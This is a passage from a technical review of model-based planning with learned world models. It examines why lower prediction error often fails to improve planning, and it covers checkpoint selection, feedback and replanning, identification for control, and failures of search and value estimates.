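If c is 0.3, a model that predicts differences of the right size has an error of 1.4. Predicting no differences gives an error of 1, and predicting them at 30% of their true size gives the lowest possible error, 0.91. The loss is therefore lower for small predicted differences when the model can't get their direction right. After LeWorldModel was trained further on Push-T, the differences it predicted in long rollouts shrank from 71% to 25% of their true size, and their direction did not measurably improve.

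The team also trained LeWorldModel with losses aimed at these differences. Some reduced the action-dependent error, but neither of the two tested in full planning measurably raised the success rate.

Collapse is the extreme case, since the encoder then removes the differences from the real outcomes as well. When the team trained LeWorldModel without the loss term that prevents collapse, the prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. Planning success fell on every task:

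| Task | Normal training | Collapsed representation |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 2% |
| Two rooms | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 56% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these rates come from a single set of 50 episodes, so they are rough, but the direction is clear. Errors measured in different representations are therefore not comparable.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Engineers usually save copies of a model during training and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Min and colleagues tested how closely improvements in ranking followed drops in prediction error over ten epochs (passes through the data) of LeWorldModel's training. On Push-T, the error fell by 82% from the first epoch to the tenth, but its shared part fell by 88% and its action-dependent part by only 22%. The rank correlation between predicted cost and physical distance rose from 0.06 to 0.19, while costs computed from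 the real outcomes would have reached 0.63. The error fell by 68% on the two-room task and by 28% on Cube, with no measurable improvement in ranking on either.

The reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task, discussed earlier, shows how much the choice of checkpoint can affect planning success. With goals 25 steps away, the success rates of its three checkpoints, from most to least accurate, were 94%, 84% and 78%. With goals 100 steps away and a budget of 150 steps, they were 26%, 14% and 80%. Each checkpoint comes from one training run and the near-goal rates from 50 episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gap between 80% and the other two distant-goal rates is clear.

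*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* also describes a validation loss that was wrong. The network contained a layer that rescales its inputs, and during validation it used running averages stored during training. These averages lagged behind the changing weights, and the layer amplified the discrepancy. One model's loss on held-out data was 0.015 when the layer computed fresh averages and 4.6 when it used the stored ones. Saving the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss therefore meant saving the epoch with the most up-to-date averages, regardless of the model's quality. Recomputing the averages fixed the problem without changing any weights.

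Smolyanskiy and Shock (*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, 2026) searched the model and its recorded data for signs that planning was about to fail. They trained a latent world model on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land softly on a pad. They saved 100 checkpoints per run and tested each by planning with CEM for 20 episodes. In one run, the average return climbed to 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

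Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. An engineer who had trained only one model could have concluded either that the method causes collapse or that it doesn't.

The researchers then screened 27 measures on 17 runs, including validation loss, the error of 25-step rollouts and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. They summarised each measure in four ways, such as its final value and its trend, which gave 108 candidate predictors. With so many candidates and so few runs, some will match the outcomes closely by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled the outcomes between runs many times and recorded the strongest correlation among the candidates each time. None of the 108 correlated with the real outcomes strongly enough to pass this test. The best candidate, the trend in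 the error of predicted total reward, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with planning results. On 12 new runs, its correlations with the two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09.

Earlier versions of the study, which first appeared in July 2026, reported that a measure the researchers devised could pick good checkpoints. The October revision withdraws that claim, which rested on one training run. The screen behind the negative result could easily have missed a moderately useful predictor, because a candidate needed a correlation of roughly 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the comparison, to pass.

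Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that the recorded data may not show the problem at all, because collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. They also found that the model barely predicts crashes. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but in rollouts that led up to a recorded crash, the model predicted only 7 to 10. The planner therefore relies mainly on the small rewards given at each step. Predictions were just as low in healthy runs, so they can't explain which runs collapse. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend testing checkpoints in closed loop, even if only for a few episodes.

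### The part of the error that can change the choice

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured model errors on plans that they had executed. They took released versions of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, continued training them in three ways, and had every version score the same 128 plans from each starting state. The extra training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method. In a first set of starting states, used for development, it clearly improved the choice of plan in only seven of them.

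Adding a constant to all the predicted costs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which plan a planner chooses. The team therefore rescales and shifts the predicted costs to bring them as close as possible to the costs computed from the real outcomes. The decision-relevant residual is the error that remains, divided by the spread of the real costs. It equals √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real costs across the plans, provided ρ is positive. Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore lowers the residual from 0.8 to 0.6.

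Squared error fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWorldModel on Cube. With DINO-WM, the residual fell by 19%, and on new starting states the retrained model's picks closed 57% of the gap between the original model's picks and picks based on the real outcomes. With LeWorldModel, the residual fell by 3% and the picks closed 8% of the gap, which could be due to chance. In the development set, this training changed the chosen plan in 80% of the Cube states, making 13% of the choices better and 16% worse.

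Across all 18 combinations, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in the residual and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. The combinations come from only six pairs of model and task, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the residual is the better predictor. Computing the residual also requires executing over a hundred plans from each state, so it cannot replace testing in a simulator.

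To use this idea in planning, Lu and colleagues combine three checkpoints from training runs with different random seeds, a method they call decision-aligned selection. For each checkpoint, the program standardizes the predicted costs of the candidate plans by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then averages the three standardized costs for each plan, adds a penalty for disagreement between the checkpoints, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Averaging partly cancels errors that only one checkpoint makes, but not errors that all three share.

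On the fixed sets of plans, this beat a single checkpoint in 12 of 18 combinations, but the median improvement was only 1.6% of the gap. Without the disagreement penalty, it did so in 16 of 18, with a median of 2.2%. Picking the one checkpoint that had chosen best in the development set gained a median of 0.3%, and training one model three times as long lost 3.1%. The clearest result in full planning was for LeWorldModel on Push-T:

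| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Released model | 88.0% |
| One checkpoint after further training | 89.6% |
| Same, with three times as many sampled plans | 89.3% |
| Three checkpoints combined | 92.0% |

The gain of 2.4 percentage points over a single checkpoint has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.5. Across the nine preregistered comparisons with LeWorldModel, the average gain was half a point, which is small for three times the planning computation. The checkpoints shared most of their errors, which limits how much averaging can help.

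### Where lower error does go with better control

A model with zero error in every state would rank every plan correctly, so there would be no mismatch between what the loss measures and what a decision needs. The simulation lemma extends this to small enough errors and is the usual justification for training on likelihood. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments, a model's limited capacity may keep the error from approaching zero even with unlimited data. When this happens, the loss determines which errors remain.

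In practice, the link between regression loss and planning performance is strongest when the test data resemble the states that good behaviour visits, as with the expert recordings in the study by Lambert and colleagues. They also found a slightly closer link when they computed the loss on whole trajectories instead of randomly mixed transitions. The link is also stronger over short distances, as with the nearer goals in the two-room task.

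Push-T is the best example from latent world models, because plain further training on recorded data both reduced the prediction error and improved the choice of plan in the two model families that Lu and colleagues tested. The share of choices that came close to the best available plan rose by 17 percentage points with LeWorldModel and by 31 with DINO-WM. In full planning, however, DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T did not change measurably from its initial 91%, although its episodes ended closer to the goal.

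Reducing error in the numbers that the planner uses also helps, up to a point. In the grid world, less noise in these numbers never reduced success. But once the noise was well below half a grid cell, reducing it further made no difference, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell and the rounded positions were already correct.

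## How feedback and replanning correct or amplify model error

The harm from a model error also depends on how often the controller observes the real system. If it measures the state after every step, a bad long-range prediction may do no harm, because each measurement replaces the predicted state with the true one. But the controller still uses the model to choose its response to each measurement, so if the model incorrectly predicts the effects of actions, every response can make things worse.

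### Poor long predictions, good control

Let x be a system's distance from its target, u the action, and x′ the distance one step later. The true dynamics are x′ = 1.2x + u, and the learned model is x′ = 1.1x + u. Starting from x = 1 with no control, the system reaches 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.3 after 20 steps, while the model predicts 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. Errors usually grow over a rollout, and here they make the prediction too low by a factor of 5.7.

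According to the model, the action u = −1.1x brings the system to its target in one step. The true next state is x′ = 1.2x − 1.1x = 0.1x, so the distance to the target shrinks by 90% at every step. The model's controller is therefore nearly as good as the best one, u = −1.2x, even though the model is useless for predicting 20 steps ahead.

An open-loop plan from this model would apply −1.1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, because the model predicts that the first action will reach the target. The remaining distance of 0.1 would then grow by 20% a step and reach 3.2 by step 20. Even occasional feedback would prevent this. If the planner replans every m steps, each plan multiplies the distance by 0.1 × 1.2^(m−1). This factor is below 1 for any m up to 13, so the distance shrinks from one plan to the next.

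### Good one-step predictions, poor control

Suppose the true dynamics are x′ = 1.1x + 2.2u and the model is still x′ = 1.1x + u. The model correctly predicts how the system moves without any action, but it understates the effect of actions by more than half. If no recorded action was larger than 0.01, the model's one-step error on the data is at most 1.2 × 0.01 = 0.012. A model whose growth factor was wrong by 0.1, as before, would have an error of 0.1 at x = 1, more than eight times as large.

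The model's controller is again u = −1.1x, but it now produces x′ = 1.1x − 2.42x = −1.32x. Each action overshoots the target and leaves the system farther away on the other side, so the next action is larger and overshoots again. After 20 steps the distance from the target is about 258, compared with 6.7 if the controller had done nothing. More feedback does more harm here, since a planner that planned once and then applied no further actions would end up 8.1 from the target.

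This is partly because the data don't cover the actions the controller takes. At x = 1, the controller's first action is 110 times as large as any in the data. Running the controller for one step would reveal the error, because the model predicts that the system will move to 0, but it moves to −1.32.

The same controller would have worked if the true effect of a unit of action had been anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.9. A gentler controller would also have worked with an effect of 2.2. One such controller, u = −0.5x, takes the real system to its target in one step, although the model predicts that it would cover less than half the distance.

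### Systems that look alike until feedback is added

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2010) contains a pair of examples well known to control engineers. When the input switches from 0 to 1, the first system's output rises smoothly towards 100 with a time constant of one second. The second system does the same but has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, like those a slow sensor or motor might add. The two responses look almost identical on a graph. *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for the control software library JuliaControl, adds measurement noise to the first response and notes that it would then be very hard to tell which model fits better.

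When a controller sets the input to the target minus the output, the first system settles within a few hundredths of a second, while the second oscillates more and more widely. Feedback makes the first system about a hundred times faster, with a time constant of 0.01 seconds. The second system's lag of 0.025 seconds is long by comparison, so each correction arrives too late. If the controller applies only a fifth of the correction, the second system is stable too. Whether the simpler model is good enough therefore depends on how strongly the controller corrects.

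Åström and Murray's other two systems, by contrast, behave very differently without feedback but almost identically with it. Given a constant input and no feedback, one settles at 100 and the other grows exponentially. Under the same feedback as before, they settle almost equally fast, at 0.990 and 1.010 times the target. As with the growth factors of 1.2 and 1.1, feedback has a much larger effect than the difference in how the systems move on their own.

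An ordinary error measure, the largest difference in response to a steady oscillation of any frequency, ranks these pairs the wrong way round. It is 4.8 for the pair that behaves differently under feedback and infinite for the pair that behaves alike. Control engineers have a more suitable measure, the Vinnicombe metric or ν-gap, which compares systems by how they behave in a feedback loop and runs from 0 to 1. JuliaControl computes 0.89 for the first pair (the textbook prints 0.98) and 0.02 for the second. Vinnicombe recommended values below a third. A controller that stabilises the model with a robustness margin of m is guaranteed to stabilise every system whose ν-gap from the model is less than m.

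Feedback can tolerate large model errors. Åström and Murray design a cruise controller from a simple model of a 1,600-kilogram car in fourth gear at 25 metres a second. By their analysis, the control loop would remain stable even if the model's response were wrong by 87% at the most sensitive frequency, provided that whatever the model leaves out is stable. For faster oscillations, at 5 radians a second, the model could be wrong by a factor of five. In simulations of a 3-degree slope, the same controller kept the largest speed error between 0.2 and 0.6 metres a second for heavier cars, other gears and speeds from 10 to 40 metres a second.

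Lecture slides from Linköping University describe feedback as both forgiving and demanding. The model usually has to be accurate only around the crossover frequency, roughly where the controller can no longer strongly correct disturbances.

### Choosing the experiment to suit the controller

Until the late 1980s, engineers usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the true system. Dissatisfaction with separating modelling from control design in this way led to a field called identification for control. The field produced about 1,500 papers between 1991 and 2003, and Gevers (2005) reviews its first 15 years in *Identification for Control*.

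The field's starting point was that a model for control should be judged by how well its controller works on the real system. Let G be the real system's response to its input, Ĝ the model's, and C the controller's response to the difference between target and output. The difference between what the loop achieves and what the engineer designed it to achieve is then

GC/(1 + GC) − ĜC/(1 + ĜC) = (G − Ĝ) × C/[(1 + GC)(1 + ĜC)]

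The last factor determines how much a model error matters. If G is 100, Ĝ is 50 and C is 1, the model is wrong by half, but the outputs are nearly the same, at 0.990 and 0.980 times the target. When GC is close to −1, the factor is very large and a small model error can ruin the design. An ordinary regression loss does not include this factor.

The engineer would need to know the controller to weight the loss correctly, but the controller has to be computed from the model. The field's answer was to fit a model, design a controller, run it on the real system, refit the model to the new data, and repeat. Because the new data are collected with that controller running, they automatically give more weight to the errors that matter for it. Ross and Bagnell's method of collecting data in rounds, described earlier, follows much the same logic.

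According to Gevers, process engineers adopted iteration quickly, partly because they had never liked switching off a plant's controller to run an experiment. Most of the improvement came after the first fit to closed-loop data. However, there is no general guarantee that the procedure will converge to the best available controller, or even to one that keeps the system stable.

Gevers gives a small simulation that varies only the data used to fit a model. The true system is stable under feedback as long as the controller's gain, its action per unit of output, is below 2.2. A program fits a model to 1,000 noisy measurements and finds the highest gain that would stabilise every model in a 95% confidence region. Over 100 repetitions, this limit averaged 1.36 with open-loop data and 2.04 with closed-loop data. In both experiments, the form of the model was exactly right and the output varied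 equally. The limit was higher with closed-loop data because they left less uncertainty about the property that determined it.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, prove more generally that the best experiment always has some controller running, under two assumptions. The first is that the model could represent the true system exactly, so that all the error comes from noise in a limited number of measurements. The second is that the controller designed from the fitted model changes smoothly with that model, including its description of the noise. For two common design methods, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal one, which nobody can compute without already knowing the system.

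Hjalmarsson and colleagues therefore also analyse an experiment that engineers can carry out. The engineers collect some of the measurements in open loop, design a controller from them, and collect the rest with that controller running. With enough data and a further stability condition, this works better than collecting all the measurements in open loop. The proof does not cover models that are too simple for the system, which is the usual situation with neural networks, and they describe the earlier arguments for that case as heuristic.

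Closed-loop data can also fail to identify the model. If the true dynamics are x′ = ax + bu and the controller always applies u = −kx, the data reveal only a − kb. In the diverging example, a = 1.1 and b = 2.2 would fit the data as well as a = −0.22 and b = 1, since both give −1.32. Knowing a − kb is enough to predict how the system will behave under the present controller but not to design a better one, so engineers add independent variation to the inputs, as Gevers did with a random target. Hjalmarsson (2009) proposes as a design principle that an experiment should reveal the properties that matter for the application and may conceal the others.

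### Why small errors cost so little in linear control

The controller u = −1.1x is optimal for a wrong model, and its cost shows a pattern that holds much more widely. Add a random disturbance with variance 1 to each step of the true system and let the cost be the average of x². The ideal controller cancels everything except the latest disturbance, so its cost is 1. If the model's growth factor is wrong by e, its controller leaves x′ = ex plus the disturbance, and the average cost is 1/(1 − e²):

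| Error in the growth factor | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 178% |
| 1 or more | unlimited |

Certainty equivalence means acting as if the fitted model were true. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyze this approach for linear systems with any number of state variables and a quadratic cost on both states and actions. They prove that if every part of the model is accurate to within a small enough ε, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε², so doubling ε quadruples this bound. The same is true when the controller sees only noisy measurements of part of the state.

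The proof first shows that an error of size ε in the model changes the computed future costs by an amount proportional to ε, and therefore changes the controller's gain by an amount proportional to ε as well. It then uses an exact formula for the cost of having the wrong gain. For one state variable and one action, the formula is

J(K) − J* = Σ(K) × (R + B²P) × (K − K*)²

Here J(K) is the average cost with gain K, J* is the lowest possible cost, and K* is the gain that achieves it. Σ(K) is the long-run variance of the state under K, R is the weight on actions in the cost, B is the true effect of actions, and P measures how much future cost a deviation causes under the best controller. The formula has no term proportional to K − K* because J is smooth and its slope is zero at K*. A small change from K* in either direction therefore hardly raises the cost. In the table's example, R is 0, B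 and P are 1, K − K* is e, and Σ(K) is 1/(1 − e²).

The error also has to be small because the variance Σ(K) grows without limit as the real system approaches instability, and beyond that point the formula no longer applies. Mania and colleagues point out that no single error threshold works for every system. Suppose the true dynamics are x′ = x + εu and the estimated model is x′ = x, in which actions have no effect. The model is wrong only by ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but it cannot be used to find a way to stabilise the system.

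The theorem's explicit threshold is very conservative. One version of the bound contains the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices. If that number is 3, the factor is about 14 million. The theorem is useful for showing how cost scales with error, but much less useful for judging whether a particular model is accurate enough.

When the model is rough, a more cautious design can be better. Dean and colleagues had earlier proposed a robust controller, which accounts for possible model error. The bound on its extra cost is proportional to ε instead of ε², but holds for larger errors. In the diverging example, an engineer who knew only that the effect of an action was between 1 and 2.2 could choose u = −0.69x, which always reduces the distance to at most 42% of its previous value. If the true effect were 1, this would be slower than u = −1.1x, which would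 reach the target at once.

More data makes certainty equivalence, which trusts the fitted model, more attractive. The error in the fitted parameters typically shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a hundred times as many measurements reduce it tenfold. The bound on extra cost then falls a hundredfold for certainty equivalence and tenfold for the robust controller.

This favourable scaling holds only when the problem is smooth, so it doesn't apply to choices between separate plans or to values that change abruptly, as at the rover's cliff edge.

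### Replanning in latent world models

Replanning gives latent world models a form of feedback, although they have neither linear dynamics nor a simple feedback rule. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much this feedback contributes. They ran the released versions of JEPA-WM and DINO-WM on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze (pushing a ball through a U-shaped maze). In each 30-step episode, the planner either executed a single plan in full or observed the result and replanned every five steps.

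They also varied the size of the CEM search. The small search scored 320 action sequences per plan, and the large one, taken from the models' released settings, scored 9,000. Each success rate comes from 144 episodes:

| Model and task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM, PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
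| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 56.9% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 16.7% | 41.0% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 16.0% | 31.9% | 64.6% | 72.9% |

Replanning did better in every row at both search sizes, though with JEPA-WM on Push-T the advantage after a large search was only one episode. But a planner that replans searches six times per episode, so with the small search it scores 1,920 sequences instead of 320. Some of its advantage may come from the extra searching rather than from observing the real state.

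Replanning's advantage on Push-T seems to come from its extra searching. Zhang and Li compared one long search with six shorter ones that used fresh observations, keeping the total amount of search equal. Planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52 (p = 0.0039).

In PointMaze, by contrast, JEPA-WM succeeded in 89.6% of episodes when it replanned with the small search, but in only 77.1% when it made a single plan with the large search. The single large search scored almost five times as many sequences, so the new observations used in replanning must have helped.

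Another of their measurements suggests why the tasks differ. They executed the candidates from the last round of the small search and measured how much worse the model's top-ranked candidate was than the best one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means doing no better than picking at random. With JEPA-WM on PointMaze, the score was 0.61. It fell to 0.06 when they ranked the candidates by the encodings of their real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. On Push-T, the same change lowered the score only from 0.58 to 0.53.

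On PointMaze, then, the main fault was in the predictions, which new observations correct. On Push-T, the distance between encodings was a poor guide to success even when the outcome was known exactly, and observing the state more often does not fix that. Zhang and Li did not directly test this explanation of the replanning results, but the two sets of measurements are consistent with it.

Replanning can also hide a model's errors in ranking plans. After the small search on PointMaze, JEPA-WM's last round of candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-ranked plan succeeded in only 56.2%. After the large search, the top-ranked plan did no better than a random candidate from the last round (75.7% against 76.9%). With replanning, the success rate was about 90% for both searches. Zhang and Li therefore recommend that researchers also report success with a single plan,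 and measure the ranking directly by executing the candidates.

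## Plans that fail although the model predicts well

Besides a transition model, a planner needs a search that finds good plans and a way to score where they end. Some planners score by a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and others by the distance from the goal. Both the search and the scoring can fail even if the model is perfect. In Zhang and Li's tests on Push-T, the main fault was not in the predictions.

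### Searches that miss the good plan

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. An agent at the start of a chain of states has ten actions. One moves it a step along the chain, and the other nine put it in a dead end for good. Only the last state gives a reward. The planner knows the true dynamics and the true value of every state. It samples m random sequences of n actions, simulates them and picks the one with the highest value. Only one of the 10ⁿ possible sequences stays on the chain, and all the others score zero. The chance of sampling the good one at least once is

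1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)^m

With 1,000 samples, this gives:

| Horizon | Possible sequences | Chance of finding the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 |

Improving the model can't help, because it is already perfect. The cross-entropy method (CEM) would do no better than random sampling, since the failing sequences all score the same and provide no basis for choosing where to sample next. But a planner that looked only one step ahead and used the true values would succeed, because those values show which action stays on the chain.

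The example is extreme, because most tasks have more than one good plan and many planners start their search from a learned policy's suggestions. Still, it helps explain why planners of this kind often look only three steps ahead.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for search failures in LeWorldModel. They replaced its predictor with the real simulator and kept the encoder, cost function and search budget the same. Success rose from 66% to 77% on Cube but fell from 88% to 86% on the two-room task. In 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes and 86 of 87 failed two-room episodes, none of the recorded candidate plans reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. These counts alone don't establish this, because the search method, CEM, will move away from good plans if the cost function scores bad ones better.

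In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test, which computes the predicted cost of a plan known to work, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image. If this cost is lower than that of every candidate CEM tried, the search failed, because the planner would have ranked the known plan first but never sampled it. If a failing candidate has an equal or lower predicted cost, the scoring is at fault.

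On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. Quadrupling the number of candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96, but JEPA-WM's only from 68 to 70. Starting CEM from recorded action sequences with starts and ends similar to the task's raised successes to 80 for DINO-WM and 79 for JEPA-WM. The goals in these tests were only six planning steps away. When that distance was doubled, half of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures.

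### Value estimates that are too high

A planner that looks three steps ahead needs an estimate of the reward after those steps. TD-MPC2, a leading system for simulated robots, searches with a form of MPPI and adds the predicted rewards over three steps to a learned value for the last predicted state. MR.Q learns a similar transition model, but only to improve its internal representation, and takes its actions directly from a policy network.

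Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then measured the effect on 17 control tasks. The search made MR.Q worse on 16 of them. It improved TD-MPC2 on 12, including 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, but made it worse on four of the five Gym tasks.

Model error does not explain the difference. MR.Q had lower error than TD-MPC2 in predicted states on 13 tasks and in predicted plan values on 11. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, MR.Q's plan values were off by 4 points and TD-MPC2's by 41, yet searching lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. The value errors can be compared because both are in units of reward, but the state errors are only roughly comparable because each system represents states in its own way.

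Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to the way the value function learns. Training moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy network would take there. Suppose that this action is really worth 50 but the value function puts it at 70. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 70.3 when it should be 50.5, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

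If the policy network controls the robot, it will soon try an action whose value is overestimated, and the poor result will lower the estimate. The error can remain when search controls the robot, because search may keep choosing other actions. Training the policy network makes this worse by pushing it towards the actions with the highest estimated values. Using search to choose the action in the target would remove the mismatch but require a separate search for each of the 256 transitions in a training batch.

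The measured value errors fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q made it overestimate values on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimates were large on the five tasks where search hurt its performance.

The remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and for scoring the ends of plans. Where data are plentiful, the ten estimates should nearly agree, so taking the lowest changes little. Where data are scarce, they can differ widely. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate is on average about 15 below the average one. Chang and colleagues combined this with search and a few smaller changes to MR.Q, and called the result MRS.Q:

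| System | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

(Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older algorithm that uses no model. The others are in thousands of points.)

MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands when it used two value functions instead of ten, so much of the improvement comes from taking the minimum of ten value functions. The minimum mattered far less on the Control Suite, where MR.Q without search scored slightly higher than MRS.Q. Giving TD-MPC2 the same minimum raised its scores by only 0.02 to 0.11. Overestimation therefore explains much of why search lowered MR.Q's scores, but less of why TD-MPC2 does poorly on Gym.

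### Distances that point the wrong way

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports that success with the most accurate LeWorldModel checkpoint fell from 94% at 25 steps to 26% at 100 steps, while the least accurate checkpoint reached 80% at 100 steps. An August 2026 follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh), traces this to the planner's objective, which is to minimize the distance between the predicted and goal encodings.

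The most accurate checkpoint could predict much further ahead than the 25 steps the planner uses. After 75 steps, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But the distance between encodings increased with the distance between positions only at short range. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart, then levelled off and fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Far from the goal, the planner could therefore improve its objective by moving the agent farther away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

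The least accurate checkpoint had more useful distances than the most accurate one. The rank correlation with true distance was 0.87 for the least accurate checkpoint and 0.45 for the most accurate. Across four checkpoints, success at 100 steps rose with this correlation. But there was only one training run per checkpoint, and the two with useful distances also received different inputs than the other two, so higher accuracy may not have made the distances less useful.

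The encodings contained the position information the planner needed, since a linear formula could recover the agent's position with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh kept the most accurate checkpoint and changed only the planner's cost function. Using the distance between recovered positions as the cost raised success at 100 steps from 26% to 88%. Using a small network that predicts how many steps separate two images raised it to 98%. The network's predictions tracked straight-line distance less closely, but they reflected the wall. Among pairs of points the same straight-line distance apart, the network rated those on opposite sides of the wall 24% farther apart than those on the same side, whereas the distance between encodings rated them 4% closer.

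The new costs raised success from 14% to 70% and 34% with LeWorldModel's released checkpoint, which predicts less accurately. The step-counting network did worse with this checkpoint because the predicted encodings were less like the real ones the network had mostly learned from. A better cost can therefore make model accuracy matter more.

Planning by physical distance to the goal can fail even when both the model and the distance are exact. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, the planner used the real simulator and the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, its success rate still fell from 92% for targets 5 steps away to 41% for targets 20 steps away. A robot may have to move its hand away from the target before it can grasp an object, and scoring a short rollout by distance penalises this detour.

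A planner can also score a plan at the wrong step. If it plans H steps ahead but executes only the first K before replanning, the state it predicts for step H may never occur. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring plans at step K instead fixed planning on Push-T and the two-room task. Summing costs along the plan helped on a broader set of tasks.

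Neither change was enough on Far Door, a navigation task where the obvious direction is misleading. The best planner that scored plans by a single latent cost, even with a learned value added, had a success rate of 26.5%. Planning through waypoints, with a local controller to move between them, raised the rate to 78.8–92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so the recorded data may account for part of the gain.

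### Replacing one part at a time

An experimenter can find the faulty part by replacing each one with its true version while keeping everything else the same:

- **The transition model:** execute every candidate in the real simulator, starting from a copy of the current state.
- **The value estimate:** from the end of each candidate, let the simulator continue under the behaviour that will really follow, and add up the rewards. If that behaviour itself involves searching, this is very expensive.
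- **The goal measure:** use the number of steps still needed, or the length of the shortest path that avoids walls. As the robot-hand example shows, physical distance is not always good enough.

If replacing a part greatly improves success, the original part was limiting the planner's success. If no replacement does, the search is the likely cause, and scoring a known solution can test this.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, combined two of these replacements. Their improved distance links each recorded encoding to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path through the links, so it follows routes that the data support instead of cutting across gaps. It is a better estimate of the remaining distance, though not the true one. They tested both distances with LeWorldModel's predictor and with the real simulator:

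| Task and steps to goal | Learned model, usual distance | Simulator, usual distance | Learned model, path distance | Simulator, path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

Each rate comes from 100 episodes. In the two-room task, the distance was clearly at fault, because perfect predictions helped only with a different distance. On Cube, replacing the model added only 7 percentage points with the usual distance, but 24 with the path distance. Replacing only one part can therefore understate its importance if another part is also faulty, so experimenters should also test replacements in combination.

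These results also cast doubt on the claim that search was the bottleneck in the two-room task. The path distance raised success from 91% to 99.8% on goals 25 steps away, with the usual number of candidates. Quadrupling the candidates while keeping the usual distance added at most 3.2 percentage points for the farthest goals on any of four tasks. Yet Gao and colleagues also reached 99% by starting the search from recorded actions and adding a second learned score. Because different changes can fix the same failure, a successful fix does not always identify a single cause.

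### Is compounding error the main obstacle?

Planning failures are not always caused by errors in the model's predictions. In the two-room task, nearly all the failures remained when the predictions were perfect, and MR.Q's search failed even though its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. On other tasks, however, the same kinds of test do point to the model's errors as the cause.

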